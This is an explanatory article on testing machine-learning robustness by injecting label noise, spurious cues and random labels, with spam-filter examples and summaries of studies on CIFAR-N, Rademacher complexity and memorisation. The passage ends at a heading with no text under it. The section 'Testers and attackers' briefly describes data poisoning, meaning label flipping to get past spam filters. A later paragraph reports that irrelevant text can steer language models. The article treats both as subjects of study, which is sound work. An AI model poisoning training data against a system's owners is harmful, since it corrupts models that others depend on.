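# Testing the robustness of machine learning by injecting noisy and spurious examples

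## What is injected, where, and what the test measures

Machine learning is a way of building programs that derive their rules from examples. To build a spam filter, for instance, engineers start with several thousand emails, called the training data, each labelled "spam" or "harmless". A training procedure adjusts the filter until its outputs mostly match the labels. The engineers hold back a second set of labelled emails, the test data, and count how many the finished filter classifies correctly.

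Injection means deliberately altering or adding examples in the training or test data while keeping a record of the changes. Researchers do it to find out how bad data affects a learned system. The injection rate is the share of examples they alter or add. Some researchers give training examples wrong labels, which is called label noise. Others plant a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but does not determine it, such as grass in photographs of cows. The animal's shape, which does determine the label, is a core feature. Others leave the training data unchanged and give the trained system irrelevant text or items whose true label they already know.

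### Robustness and generalisation

The usual name for what these tests measure is robustness, a word that *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey of the research, found to be ill-defined. A usable definition comes from Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*. It has four parts: a target that should stay stable, a modifier that changes, a domain of changes to consider, and a tolerance for how far the target may move. For a spam filter the target might be the share of spam it catches and the modifier the labels in its training data. The domain could be any random flipping of up to 20% of those labels, and the tolerance a loss of five percentage points. In symbols, a target T is robust to a modifier M if

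d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in the domain,

where d is the distance between the target's original value and its value after the change, and α is the tolerance. The "do" comes from the study of causation. It marks that someone has set M to the value m, as opposed to merely finding it there, and setting it is exactly what a tester does by injection.

On this account, saying only that a model "is robust" means very little. The right tolerance also depends on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote would allow much less change in a model that supports clinical decisions than in one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

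Generalisation is narrower than robustness. A model generalises if it makes few errors on new examples from the same distribution as its training data. In practice, the training and test examples usually come from randomly splitting one dataset. Freiesleben and Grote call generalisation necessary but not sufficient for robustness. "Necessary" is perhaps a little strong, since a filter that lets every message through can generalise poorly and still be perfectly stable under any change of wording. Their point seems to be that nobody would care about the stability of such a filter.

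A toy experiment shows why good generalisation is not enough. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but fell to random guessing once the positions no longer matched the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules fitted the original pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), so testing on more pictures of the same kind cannot show which rule the network learned.

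The same thing happens with medical images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used microscope images of healthy and cancerous tissue from two hospitals whose slides differ in colour. They picked the images so that 98% of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98% of the cancerous tissue from the other. Their network scored 99.0% on 200 held-out images with the same bias. On a test set in which all four combinations of hospital and diagnosis were equally common, it scored 55.3% overall and 9.2% on the combination it handled worst. The held-out set contained only two images of each rare combination. The network's only two errors on that set were both images of one rare combination, so failing completely on that combination lowered its score by only one percentage point.

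### Two kinds of error

Accuracy has a second weakness, which is that it merges two different mistakes. A false positive is a case the system accepts or flags although it should not. A false negative is a case it rejects or misses although it should not. For a spam filter, "positive" means "flagged as spam". Take an invented filter and a test set of 1,000 emails, 200 of them spam:

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through |
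|---|---|---|
| **Spam (200)** | 180 true positives | 20 false negatives |
| **Harmless (800)** | 16 false positives | 784 true negatives |

The filter classifies 964 of 1,000 messages correctly, an accuracy of 96.4%. It misses 10% of the spam and flags 2% of the harmless mail. Most users would mind the flagged harmless mail more, since missing a job offer is worse than seeing an unwanted advertisement.

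A filter that flagged nothing would still score 80%. Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues (2022) warn in *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* that when one class is nine times as large as the other, always guessing the larger class earns 90%, so they report the F1 score instead. For each class, F1 combines the share of the system's assignments to that class that are correct with the share of the class's actual members that it finds. They then average the scores over the classes. By that measure, the invented filter gets 0.94 and the filter that flags nothing gets 0.44. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* criticizes most evaluations of robustness for still relying on ordinary performance metrics such as accuracy without a theoretical justification.

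### The common procedure

Budach and colleagues ran a nearly textbook injection test on tables of data about subjects such as loans, house prices and phone customers. They split each classification or regression dataset into 80% training and 20% test data, and measured how a range of standard algorithms performed on a clean version. Then they damaged the data at rates from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, ran every setting with five random seeds, and averaged the results. They nested the selection, so the rows altered at a rate of 0.2 included those altered at 0.1.

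The clean baseline is necessary for comparison. Several rates are necessary because damage may not grow in proportion to the rate. On the phone-customer data, the performance of two linear models dropped steeply at around the point where half the training labels were wrong, while the other models declined more evenly. Some of the algorithms also gave very different results from one seed to the next, so a single run could have been misleading.

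The same design can be used with language models. Tülu 3, an openly released model, tended to write "i hope it is correct" when it answered two-part mathematics questions. To find the source, *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) varied how many fine-tuning examples contained the phrase and how many had it removed. The frequency of the phrase in the model's answers changed with this mix. The phrase never appeared when no examples contained it, which rules out earlier training as the source.

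The record of alterations makes this kind of inference possible. It gives the tester two versions of a dataset that differ only in listed ways, so the tester can attribute a difference in the outcome to the alteration, using repeated runs to allow for chance. In data as people find it, nobody knows for certain which labels are wrong or which coincidences a model has picked up, and a poor score could have many causes. The tester can also later examine the altered examples separately.

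In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), researchers replaced the word "okay" with "chicken" in a late-stage training mixture of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and retrained the model. They then started each model's answer to a factorisation problem with "Chicken". The model trained on the unedited data invented a problem about chicken nuggets, while the model trained on the edited data solved the problem it was given. The edit had created a new cue for reasoning but had not removed the old one, since "okay" still improved accuracy, as it had before this stage of training. A record of the tester's changes can therefore miss habits that the model learned from other data.

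### Training data or test data

Injecting bad examples into training data shows what a model learns from them, while injecting them into test data shows how an already trained model handles them. The two effects are easy to confuse because both lower the model's score. Budach and colleagues ran separate experiments with damaged training data, damaged test data, and both, which helps to tell the effects apart.

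When only the training data had wrong labels, most of the classifiers lost no more than 10% in F1 with a fifth of the labels wrong. When only the test data had wrong labels, the models were unaffected, but 20% wrong labels made them look up to about 10% worse than they were. A team might scrap a good model as a result. When both had wrong labels, scores fell at first, then began to rise once the share of wrong labels passed one divided by the number of classes. With two classes, this happens because a model trained on mostly wrong labels learns the wrong answers, which are then scored as correct against test labels that are also mostly wrong.

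Missing values, which the researchers simulated by overwriting entries with placeholders such as −1 for an age, had a different effect. Placeholders in the training data did surprisingly little harm to most classifiers, but placeholders in the test data made performance fall faster, eventually below that of always guessing the larger class. Performance fell less when the training data also contained placeholders. The kind of damage therefore determines whether it does more harm in the training data or the test data.

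### One spam filter, four injections

Suppose the filter in the table learned from 10,000 emails in the same proportions, 2,000 spam and 8,000 harmless. All the figures for this filter are invented.

**Flipped labels.** The tester flips 10% of the training labels at random and keeps the test set clean. About 200 spam emails are now labeled "harmless", and about 800 harmless ones are labeled "spam". Nearly a third of the 2,600 emails labeled "spam" are therefore harmless, so even a 10% flip rate does a lot of damage to the smaller class. The main measure is the number of false positives. If it stays near 16, the correct labels have outweighed the wrong ones, but if it rises to 60, the filter has learned the errors.

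Real labeling mistakes may well be worse than random ones, so a model that passes a test with random errors may still fail with real ones. Sculley and Cormack (2008), in *Filtering Email Spam in the Presence of Noisy User Feedback*, found that the often mistaken and sometimes malicious labels users supply when they report spam could harm or even break the best filters of the time. Their remedies worked for uniform random errors, but users' natural errors remained difficult. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024), in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*, cite a similar gap for photographs, where human errors reduced performance by up to 6% more than artificial flips between the same classes at the same rates.

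**An added word.** Next the tester puts a harmless word, say "lantern", into 95% of the training spam and none of the harmless mail. If the test set has the same bias, 190 of its 200 spam emails contain the word. A filter that looked only for "lantern" would make ten errors in 1,000 and score 99.0%, compared with 96.4% for a filter that doesn't rely on the word. The tester then removes the word from the spam and puts it into all the harmless mail. The filter that looks only for "lantern" now misses all the spam and flags all the harmless mail. An actual filter would probably score somewhere between these two filters, and the drop in its accuracy measures how much it relies on the word.

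*UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding spurious cues in text classifiers, uses this kind of comparison as a first screen. It takes examples that contain the cue but whose true label contradicts it, and checks whether the model predicts the cue's label more often on these than on examples without the cue. Here, that means comparing harmless emails that contain "lantern" with emails that don't. The biased training set has no harmless emails with the word, but the tester knows which word to add and can make as many as needed.

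**Irrelevant sentences.** The tester adds two sentences about the weather to every test email and runs the finished spam filter on them without retraining it. The labels stay valid, since spam with a weather report is still spam, and each email can be compared with its unaltered copy. These comparisons can reveal changes that partly cancel out in the overall accuracy. For example, if accuracy drops from 96.4% to 95.4%, the pairs might show that the irrelevant text changed 30 verdicts, 20 from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The tester would not learn from this test where the weakness came from, and would need a second run with different sentences to find out whether the weather or the extra length caused the changes.

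Large language models have the same weakness. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) reports that irrelevant text could steer models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters towards a range of behaviours. The experimenters searched for texts that had an effect, so their result shows that such texts exist but doesn't measure how much an average irrelevant sentence changes a model's behaviour.

**Known harmless messages.** The mail that reaches a spam filter in daily use isn't labeled as spam or harmless. A tester can still estimate the false positive rate, without labeling that mail, by adding 500 emails known to be harmless and counting how many the filter flags. If it flags 15, the rate is about 3%, give or take 1.5 percentage points for chance. (Researchers use decoys, items known to be false that they mix in with real ones, in the same way.) The count doesn't measure how much spam the filter misses, and the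 estimate becomes less reliable the less the added emails resemble the harmless mail that the filter's users ordinarily receive.

Confirming that an email is "certainly harmless" also takes work. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes a public collection of 92,189 emails with a "gold standard" file of correct labels. Its makers started with the verdicts of existing spam filters and had humans judge the emails on which the filters disagreed, so an error shared by all the filters could go unnoticed. A website later invited visitors to vote on emails from the collection.

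The same check works on parts of a model. Sparse autoencoders split a language model's internal activity into separate features, and some researchers report features that seem to represent reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) tests such features by inserting a few of the words that most strongly activate them into text that contains no reasoning. If a feature then responds strongly, it is probably tracking vocabulary rather than reasoning.

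### Testers and attackers

Label flipping, the first of the four injections, is also one of the oldest attacks on spam filters. *BadLabel* (2023) traces it back to work in 2010 that deliberately labelled harmless emails "spam" to get past detection. Injecting examples into training data to change a model's behaviour against its owner's wishes is called data poisoning, though the altered file may look exactly like one made by a tester.

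Testers and attackers have different purposes, and a tester records and shares what was injected, while an attacker has every reason to hide it. They usually choose examples differently too. A tester studying the effects of ordinary carelessness picks at random, while an attacker picks whatever does the most harm. This third difference is the least dependable, because testers sometimes want the worst case. *BadLabel*, for example, presents a label-flipping attack designed to give noise-resistant training methods a harder test. *A.I. Robustness* divides the research into robustness against adversarial changes and robustness against natural ones. Robustness against one does not imply robustness against the other. A filter that withstands 1,000 random label flips may still fail after far fewer well-chosen ones.

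## Wrong labels added to training data

A tester who flips 10% of a spam filter's training labels at random knows how many labels are wrong, but the damage also depends on which ones. Real labeling mistakes are more common on some examples than on others. People who label photographs confuse trucks with cars far more often than with frogs, and they probably confuse a blurred truck more often than a sharp one. A small number of such errors can do as much harm as a much larger number of random ones.

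### The noise table

Researchers describe label noise with a table of probabilities that has a row for each true class and a column for each observed class. Here is an invented one for three kinds of photograph:

| True class | Labelled "car" | Labelled "truck" | Labelled "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Car** | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| **Truck** | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.02 |
| **Ship** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

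To inject the noise, a program draws a label for each training image using the probabilities in the table row for its true class. An image of a truck keeps its label 70% of the time and is relabeled "car" 28% of the time.

Noise of this kind is class-dependent, because the chance of an error depends only on the true class. Uniform noise is a special case in which every class has the same noise rate η and all wrong labels are equally likely. With K classes, the diagonal entries of the table are 1 − η and the others are η/(K − 1). At a noise rate of 20%, each row of a three-class table would contain one 0.8 and two 0.1s. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes two cruder class-dependent tables that experimenters often use. In one, each class flips only to the next class on the list, and in the other, classes swap labels in pairs.

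In example-dependent noise the table itself changes from one image to the next:

T(i, j, x) = P(observed class = j | true class = i, image = x)

The chance of a wrong label can vary among examples of the same class. A truck seen from the front might keep its label 95% of the time, and a truck in fog only 50%. Writing a separate table of label probabilities for each of 50,000 images is impractical, so testers use a rule. They might flip the labels of the examples closest to another class, or only the labels within one group of people.

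### How two flip rates change the best guess

With two classes the effect of a noise table takes one line of algebra. Let 1 stand for spam and 0 for harmless. Let a be the chance that a harmless email gets the label "spam", and b the chance that a spam email gets the label "harmless". Now take all emails that look a certain way, and let p be the share of them that really are spam. An email in this group can carry the label 1 because it is spam and kept its label, which has probability (1 − b)p, or because it is harmless and its label flipped, which has probability a(1 − p). Adding the two gives

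observed P(1) = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + (1 − a − b)p.

If a classifier is trained on enough of these labels, its estimate will approach the observed probability, and its best guess will be "spam" whenever that probability is above one half.

Suppose that half of all emails are spam, and that in one group the proportion p is 0.7, so the right guess for that group is "spam". Let a be the fraction of harmless emails mislabeled as spam, and b the fraction of spam mislabeled as harmless. If a and b are both 0.2, the proportion of the group labeled spam is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.62, and the best guess is still "spam". If a is 0 and b is 0.4, the proportion is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and the best guess changes to "harmless". In both cases, 20% of all labels are wrong.

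Solving for p shows which emails are at risk. The best guess is "spam" when

p > (½ − a) / (1 − a − b).

When a equals b, the right-hand side is ½ at any noise rate below one half, so no verdict changes. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, it is 0.83, and every email with a p between 0.5 and 0.83 gets the wrong verdict. Clear cases still get the right verdict, since an email that is certainly spam has an observed probability of 0.6. The noise also leaves emails ranked correctly by how likely they are to be spam, so someone who knew a and b could repair the filter by moving its cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3.

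Oyen, Kucer and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, analyze label noise with many classes. The probability of observing a label is the sum of the true classes' probabilities, each weighted by its entry in the noise table. Under uniform noise, the true class remains the most common label until the noise rate reaches what they call the tipping point, (c − 1)/c, where c is the number of classes. This is 50% for two classes, 90% for ten and 99.9% for a thousand. If all mislabeled examples of a class get the same wrong label, the tipping point is 50% for any number of classes. Accuracy holds up fairly well below the tipping point and drops sharply above it. These figures assume that every class has the same noise rate, which is why the lopsided spam example could go wrong at only 20%.

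### Learning from a limited number of noisy examples

All of this assumes plenty of data. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) ask how many examples a learner needs when some of the labels are wrong. They imagine a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching travellers. Sometimes a search misses a smuggler's contraband, or finds contraband that someone else hid in an innocent traveller's luggage. The official has a finite list of possible rules, one of which is correct, and wants a high probability of choosing a rule that is nearly correct.

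Without noise, the official can pick any rule that agrees with every search so far. A single wrong label may leave no such rule, so Angluin and Laird's learner picks the rule with the fewest disagreements instead. The proof that this works is short. Suppose each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, and a rule is mistaken about a share d of travellers. The rule disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label right, or when the rule is right and the label wrong. That happens with probability

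d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The correct rule has d = 0 and disagrees at the rate η. If η is below one half, every other rule disagrees more often, and with enough examples the difference becomes detectable. The official does not need to know η beforehand, because the lowest disagreement rate among all the rules estimates it.

Learning takes more examples as the noise rate η approaches one half, because the gap between a good rule and a bad one shrinks. According to *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise*, if the noise rate is ½ − Δ, the number of examples that suffices grows with 1/Δ², ignoring logarithmic factors. By that formula, going from 20% noise to 40% takes nine times as many examples, and going from 20% to 45% takes 36 times as many. Noise can also increase computing time. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the rule with the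 fewest disagreements is intractable in general, even for rules as simple as "all of these features must be present", although they gave an efficient method for one important family of rules.

The theorem assumes that the errors are random. A learner can tolerate only a small share of errors chosen by an adversary. The theorem also assumes that the errors are independent of the example, and a case from the same paper shows why this matters. Suppose there are two kinds of item, A and B, and both are positive. A makes up 10% of items and has the wrong label 60% of the time, while B makes up 90% and has the wrong label 48% of the time. The overall noise rate is 49.2%, so the correct rule, "everything is positive", disagrees with 49.2% of the labels. The false rule "only B is positive" disagrees with 47.2%, so a learner that minimizes disagreements would choose it, and more data would make that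 choice more certain. An average noise rate below one half is therefore not enough if the rate is above one half in some part of the data.

### A hundred random labels for each true one

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration of robustness to label noise, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The researchers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and added as many as 100 randomly labelled copies of images for every correctly labelled image. Their best network still classified 91% of clean test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

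The result is less surprising than it sounds because the correct label was still the most common one on average. One in ten random labels is correct by chance, so about 11 of every 101 labels were correct, while each wrong digit appeared about ten times. The noise rate was 90/101, or 89%, just below the 90% tipping point that Oyen and colleagues later derived for ten classes.

Rolnick and colleagues kept all the clean examples and added noisy ones, whereas most experimenters replace correct labels with wrong ones. They found that removing correctly labeled examples does more harm than adding mislabeled ones. The network still needed more clean examples as the noise increased. With ten randomly labeled digits per clean one, it needed about 2,000 clean digits to reach 90% accuracy, and with fifty, about 10,000.

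They also tried class-dependent noise, with 20 noisy labels per clean one. Performance stayed close to that under uniform noise until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the right one. Using wrong labels that named easily confused digits made little difference. The chance of an error did not depend on the image itself in any of these experiments.

### Early learning

Networks that train on noisy labels tend to fit the correctly labelled examples first and the wrongly labelled ones later, a pattern known as early learning. Wei and colleagues cite several studies that observed it with synthetic noise. A large network can fit even completely random labels, so it eventually learns the wrong ones too, and its accuracy on new examples then suffers. A common precaution is to stop training before that happens.

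Rolnick and colleagues suggest a mechanism that could help explain this. A network learns from small batches of examples, each of which pushes its parameters in some direction. Random wrong labels push in all directions and roughly cancel out, while correct labels push the same way and add up. Consistent with this explanation, larger batches made their networks more robust to noise. Wrong labels presumably have more influence later in training, when the network already fits the correct labels and those labels change its parameters little.

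The effects of wrong labels cancel out only if the errors are unrelated to the images. If the annotators labeled most deer with a certain kind of head "horse", those errors would all push the network in the same direction, and it could learn them as early as any other pattern.

### Errors by paid annotators

To find out whether human errors behave differently, Wei and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Three workers labelled each image, at a base rate of three cents for ten images. The resulting datasets, together with a similar one for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, are called CIFAR-N. Because the original labels are almost free of errors, researchers can use them to identify which new labels are wrong.

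The three labels can be combined in several ways. A majority vote leaves 9% of the labels wrong, and taking one worker's label per image leaves about 18% wrong. For a harder test, the researchers used a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, which raises the noise rate to 40%. This last set overstates how often the workers made mistakes, but every wrong label in it came from one of them.

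The errors are spread unevenly within most classes. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each class into five clusters of similar pictures and compared the flip rates. If the noise depended only on class, the rates would be the same in every cluster, apart from chance. The rates differed significantly in nine of the ten classes, all except cars.

The researchers then made synthetic labels from the same class-level noise table as the human ones. The two versions of the data therefore had the same noise rate and the same mix of confusions, and differed only in which images had the wrong labels. A standard network that scored 92.9% with clean labels gave these results:

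| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| 40% | 86.7% | 77.7% |

Human errors in 9% of the labels did nearly as much damage as synthetic errors in 40%. Lim and colleagues cite a gap of up to 6%, which comes from the sets with one worker's label per image. In the 40% set, the gap is nine points.

On CIFAR-100 the gap was only 1.2 points, even though 40% of the labels were wrong. This may be partly because the human errors in about half of the classes could be mistaken for class-dependent noise. Some of the errors are also debatable. For example, several pictures officially labeled "flatfish" show a man holding a flatfish, and workers tended to choose "man".

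Lim and colleagues investigated why human errors are harder to resist. They trained 1,500 networks on the CIFAR-N images, each time leaving out a random part of a chosen set of examples. This let them estimate how often a network predicts an image's wrong label when that image is missing from the training data. Networks rarely predicted a synthetic wrong label without training on that image, so they could only learn these errors one at a time, by memorising them. They predicted more of the human errors. A network trained without a particular deer image would still classify it as a horse, because similar deer in its training data were labelled "horse". When Lim and colleagues plotted these images by similarity, many formed tight clusters inside the correct class.

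### Where in the data the errors fall

Oyen and colleagues found that the harm done by wrong labels depends on whether they can move the boundary between classes. They generated points from overlapping classes whose true probabilities they knew, and compared several ways of choosing which labels to flip. Flipping the points farthest from any boundary did the most harm, lowering accuracy significantly even at noise rates of 10% and 20%. One explanation is that flipping a borderline point, the kind of ambiguous example people mislabel, shifts an existing boundary slightly, while flipping a block of typical points creates a new boundary in the middle of a class.

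Their results for photographs are less dramatic. They flipped labels according to the visual similarity of the images, which only roughly approximates the true probabilities. When each class could flip to any of five others, an ordinary network reached 78.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 20% example-dependent noise, compared with 80.8% with class-dependent noise. At 40% noise, the figures were 63.7% and 66.9%. The difference was larger on CIFAR-100, where 40% noise gave 39.3% and 47.8%.

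Lim and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using synthetic noise that imitates the clusters of errors they had seen. They chose random points within a class and gave every image near those points the label of the closest other class. At a noise rate of 35% on CIFAR-10, the five existing training methods they tested scored between 4.5 and 9 points lower with clustered errors than with errors near the boundary. Tests meant to be realistic often use noise near the boundary, and these results suggest that such noise may still be too easy.

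### Errors from web searches

Web searches are another source of wrong labels, since anyone can build a dataset by searching for "ladybug" and saving the pictures. *Understanding Deep Learning on Controlled Noisy Labels* (Jiang and Yang, 2020) describes a controlled experiment on such labels by researchers at Google. They searched the web for class names and had three to five annotators check each of nearly 213,000 images. They then replaced between 0 and 80% of the images in two clean datasets with images whose web label was wrong. In one of the datasets, Stanford Cars, the task is to tell car models apart.

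Web errors reduced accuracy less than synthetic ones. With 60% of the training images replaced, a network trained on Stanford Cars reached an accuracy of 0.66 with web errors and 0.09 with synthetic errors. The opposite happened with CIFAR-N, so realistic noise is not generally harder to learn from than synthetic noise.

The two kinds of error have different origins. A CIFAR-N worker had to choose one of ten classes, so every mistake labelled an image of one class as another. A search for "ladybug" may return a fly, which looks somewhat like a ladybug but belongs to no class in the dataset, so the error doesn't mislabel an image of another class. Rolnick and colleagues had seen a similar effect when they added randomly labelled images from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10. Accuracy fell only about half as much as it did with mislabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself, and adding images of pure static did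 not reduce accuracy.

Web errors cause one difficulty that synthetic errors don't. Jiang and Yang report that networks trained on web labels may not learn the correct patterns first, at least when the classes are as similar as car models. Stopping training early may then help little. They recommend starting from a network already trained on clean data.

### Biased errors in tables of data

Most of this work concerns images, but *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025), a benchmark published in the database journal PVLDB, tests 22 models on 15 tabular datasets about subjects such as hospital stays, credit and unemployment. It includes six types of noise, but most of its experiments compare random flipping with what it calls biased noise. Biased noise flips labels mostly in one direction, as in the binary example, but only within one subgroup, where it changes 30% of them. In the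 data on high blood pressure, for example, it changes some poor people's labels from "has hypertension" to "does not", to imitate diagnoses that doctors miss when patients have little access to care.

Random noise did little harm to the best models. Robust-GBDT, a decision-tree method designed for noisy labels, averaged 85.4% accuracy with clean labels and 84.3% with 30 to 40% of them wrong. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of model, fell from 83.4% to 78.1%. But accuracy slightly understates the harm to the better models. Jackson and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Robust-GBDT's AUC fell from 83.0% to 79.0%.

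Biased noise in about 7% of all labels reduced the AUC of ResNet, a neural network, by 4.4% on average. Random errors in 30 to 40% of the labels reduced it by about 5%. An overall noise rate of 7% is misleading when one group has a rate of 30%.

In some datasets, the damage hardly affected the overall scores. On the unemployment data, accuracy stayed at around 97% under biased noise, but the share of actual positive cases that a model found became very different across racial groups, with a gap of about 0.79 for logistic regression. Only 3 or 4% of the examples in that dataset belong to the smaller class, so errors on it barely affect accuracy.

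The ranking of the models also depended on the type of noise. Under random noise, methods based on boosted decision trees were the most dependable. Under biased noise, the best transformer (a network that can weigh each column of the table differently for each row) lost a third less AUC than XGBoost, the most robust of the boosted trees. The transformer's results varied more across configurations, so part of its advantage depends on careful tuning.

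### Loss correction and sample selection

Loss correction is one of two ideas behind many methods for training on noisy labels. During training, the program multiplies the network's predicted probabilities by the noise table before comparing them with the observed labels. With a = 0 and b = 0.4, a prediction of 0.7 becomes 0.42, which matches the rate in the noisy labels, so training keeps the prediction at the true value of 0.7. The method needs a good estimate of the table, and it normally applies the same table to every example.

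Sample selection relies on early learning. Examples that the network fits easily probably have correct labels, so the program trains on those and ignores the rest. In a version called co-teaching, two networks train side by side, and each picks the examples that the other learns from. Sample selection works only to the extent that wrong labels are harder to fit than correct ones.

Wei and colleagues ran both methods on CIFAR-10 with the 40% noise described above. The last row adds DivideMix, a more complex method that also selects examples but still uses the suspect images, without relying on their labels.

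| Method | Accuracy, synthetic errors | Accuracy, human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 86.7% | 77.7% |
| Loss correction | 86.9% | 79.8% |
| Co-teaching | 85.7% | 83.8% |
| DivideMix | 93.6% | 92.6% |

Loss correction beats co-teaching by about one point on synthetic errors but loses to it by four points on human errors. The ranking also reverses at the lower noise rates, apart from one tie. The synthetic errors here are class-dependent, which suits loss correction better than uniform noise with a wrongly estimated table would. The ranking could differ again on uniform noise.

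Loss correction does poorly on human errors because one table cannot describe flip rates that vary within a class. Co-teaching lost only two points on human errors, while ordinary training lost nine. This is surprising because networks can learn human errors without memorising them, which should have made selection much less effective. Co-teaching probably held up because many human errors fall on ambiguous images, which are hard to fit whatever their label, and leaving those out helps more than it harms. With synthetic errors, co-teaching did slightly worse than ordinary training, perhaps because it discarded useful examples.

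DivideMix's ranking was more stable, as it was far ahead of the other three methods in both columns. Its lead doesn't come only from how it handles wrong labels, because it also uses two networks and additional ways of varying the images.

Oyen and colleagues found that no method was best in every test. The methods included CleanLab, which removes examples it identifies as mislabelled, and MixUp, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, where all the wrong labels for a class were the same, CleanLab raised accuracy from 58.9% to 83.4%. At 60% noise, beyond the tipping point, it lowered accuracy from 35.3% to 21.7%. On CIFAR-100 it did worse than ordinary training even at 20% noise, where MixUp helped. The researchers suggest that CleanLab needs a reasonably accurate network to begin with, because it uses the network's predictions to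 decide which labels are wrong.

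## Randomly labelled examples used to measure generalisation and memorisation

If a tester picks an image's label at random, a network can predict that label only by luck or by memorising the image. Its score on randomly labelled training data therefore measures memorisation. With some care, testers can also use this score to calculate an upper limit on the network's errors on new data. Adding deliberately wrong labels can also help them find labels that are wrong by accident.

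### Networks that fit any labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing every training label with a random one. A small version of Google's Inception network learned all 50,000 random labels. It scored 9.8% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. When trained on the true labels with the same settings, it again got every training image right, but scored 86% on the test images. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels, although the researchers had not tuned any settings for the task. Networks could even learn random labels for images made of random pixels.

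These results undermined the usual explanation of why networks generalise. A model that can express only a few rules is unlikely to fit a large training set by accident, so if it does fit, it has probably found a real pattern. Theorists had several measures of this limit, or capacity, and each bounded how far the test error could exceed the training error. But a network that can fit any labels would have fitted the true ones whether or not it had found a pattern. The gap between training and test accuracy grew from 14 points to 90 when only the labels changed. Capacity cannot explain this difference, because it depends on the network and perhaps the images, and both stayed the same.

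Another explanation was regularisation, meaning techniques that discourage a network from fitting its training data too closely, such as a penalty on large parameters. Zhang and colleagues found that these techniques helped only a little. They raised Inception's test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 86% to 89%, and on ImageNet the network still learned about 90% of the random labels with regularisation. However, an older network, AlexNet, failed to learn random labels when trained with a penalty on large parameters.

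A network does not need to be especially large to fit any set of labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can produce any labelling of n examples with d input values each. For CIFAR-10 that is roughly 100,000 parameters, and the networks in the experiment had more than a million.

### Rademacher complexity

One of the capacity measures, Rademacher complexity, is itself defined by random labels. Take n examples and flip a coin for each to get a label σ of +1 or −1. Then search the set H of all rules the model can express for the rule h that matches these labels best. The complexity is the average result over many rounds of coin flips:

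R(H) = average over σ of [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ].

Each product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 if the rule matches the coin flip and −1 if it does not, so the sum divided by n equals twice the accuracy minus one. If the best rule typically matches 60% of the coin flips, the complexity is 0.2. A set with only one rule has a complexity of 0, because a fixed rule matches half the coin flips on average. A set that can match every sequence of flips has a complexity of 1.

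The measure is useful because of a theorem about the error on new data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

This is a strong guarantee when the complexity is 0.05, but when the complexity is 1 it limits the error only to something above 100%, which guarantees nothing. Zhang and colleagues concluded that it guaranteed nothing for their networks.

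But the theorem covers every rule the network could express, and training reaches only some of them. The 2020 paper *Generalization by Recognizing Confusion* repeated the experiment with self-adaptive training, a method that gradually replaces the given labels with the network's own predictions. Networks trained this way did not fit random labels, and their measured complexity approached zero as the training set grew. So a training method can have low complexity even when the network it trains has high complexity.

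*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Becker, Konrad et al., 2026) measures memorisation during normal training. The researchers gave each ImageNet image a random label in addition to its correct one. The main network learned only from the correct labels. A single extra layer was trained to predict the random labels from the network's internal description of each image, without influencing that description. By the end of training, the layer got about 70% of them right, so the description must have contained enough detail to tell most of the images apart. The same kind of layer got almost none right when attached near the input, so the network has to process the raw detail of an image into a form that a single layer can use.

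Becker and colleagues then penalised the network whenever the extra layer succeeded. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but on CIFAR-100 even a small penalty lowered it. They suspect that memorisation helps when the training data contain very few examples of some kinds of image, since a network may have to memorise the only unusual lamp it is trained on to recognise another. Evidently a network can memorise without generalising poorly, so a high score on random labels does not by itself show that a network is bad.

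### RATT: a bound from random labels

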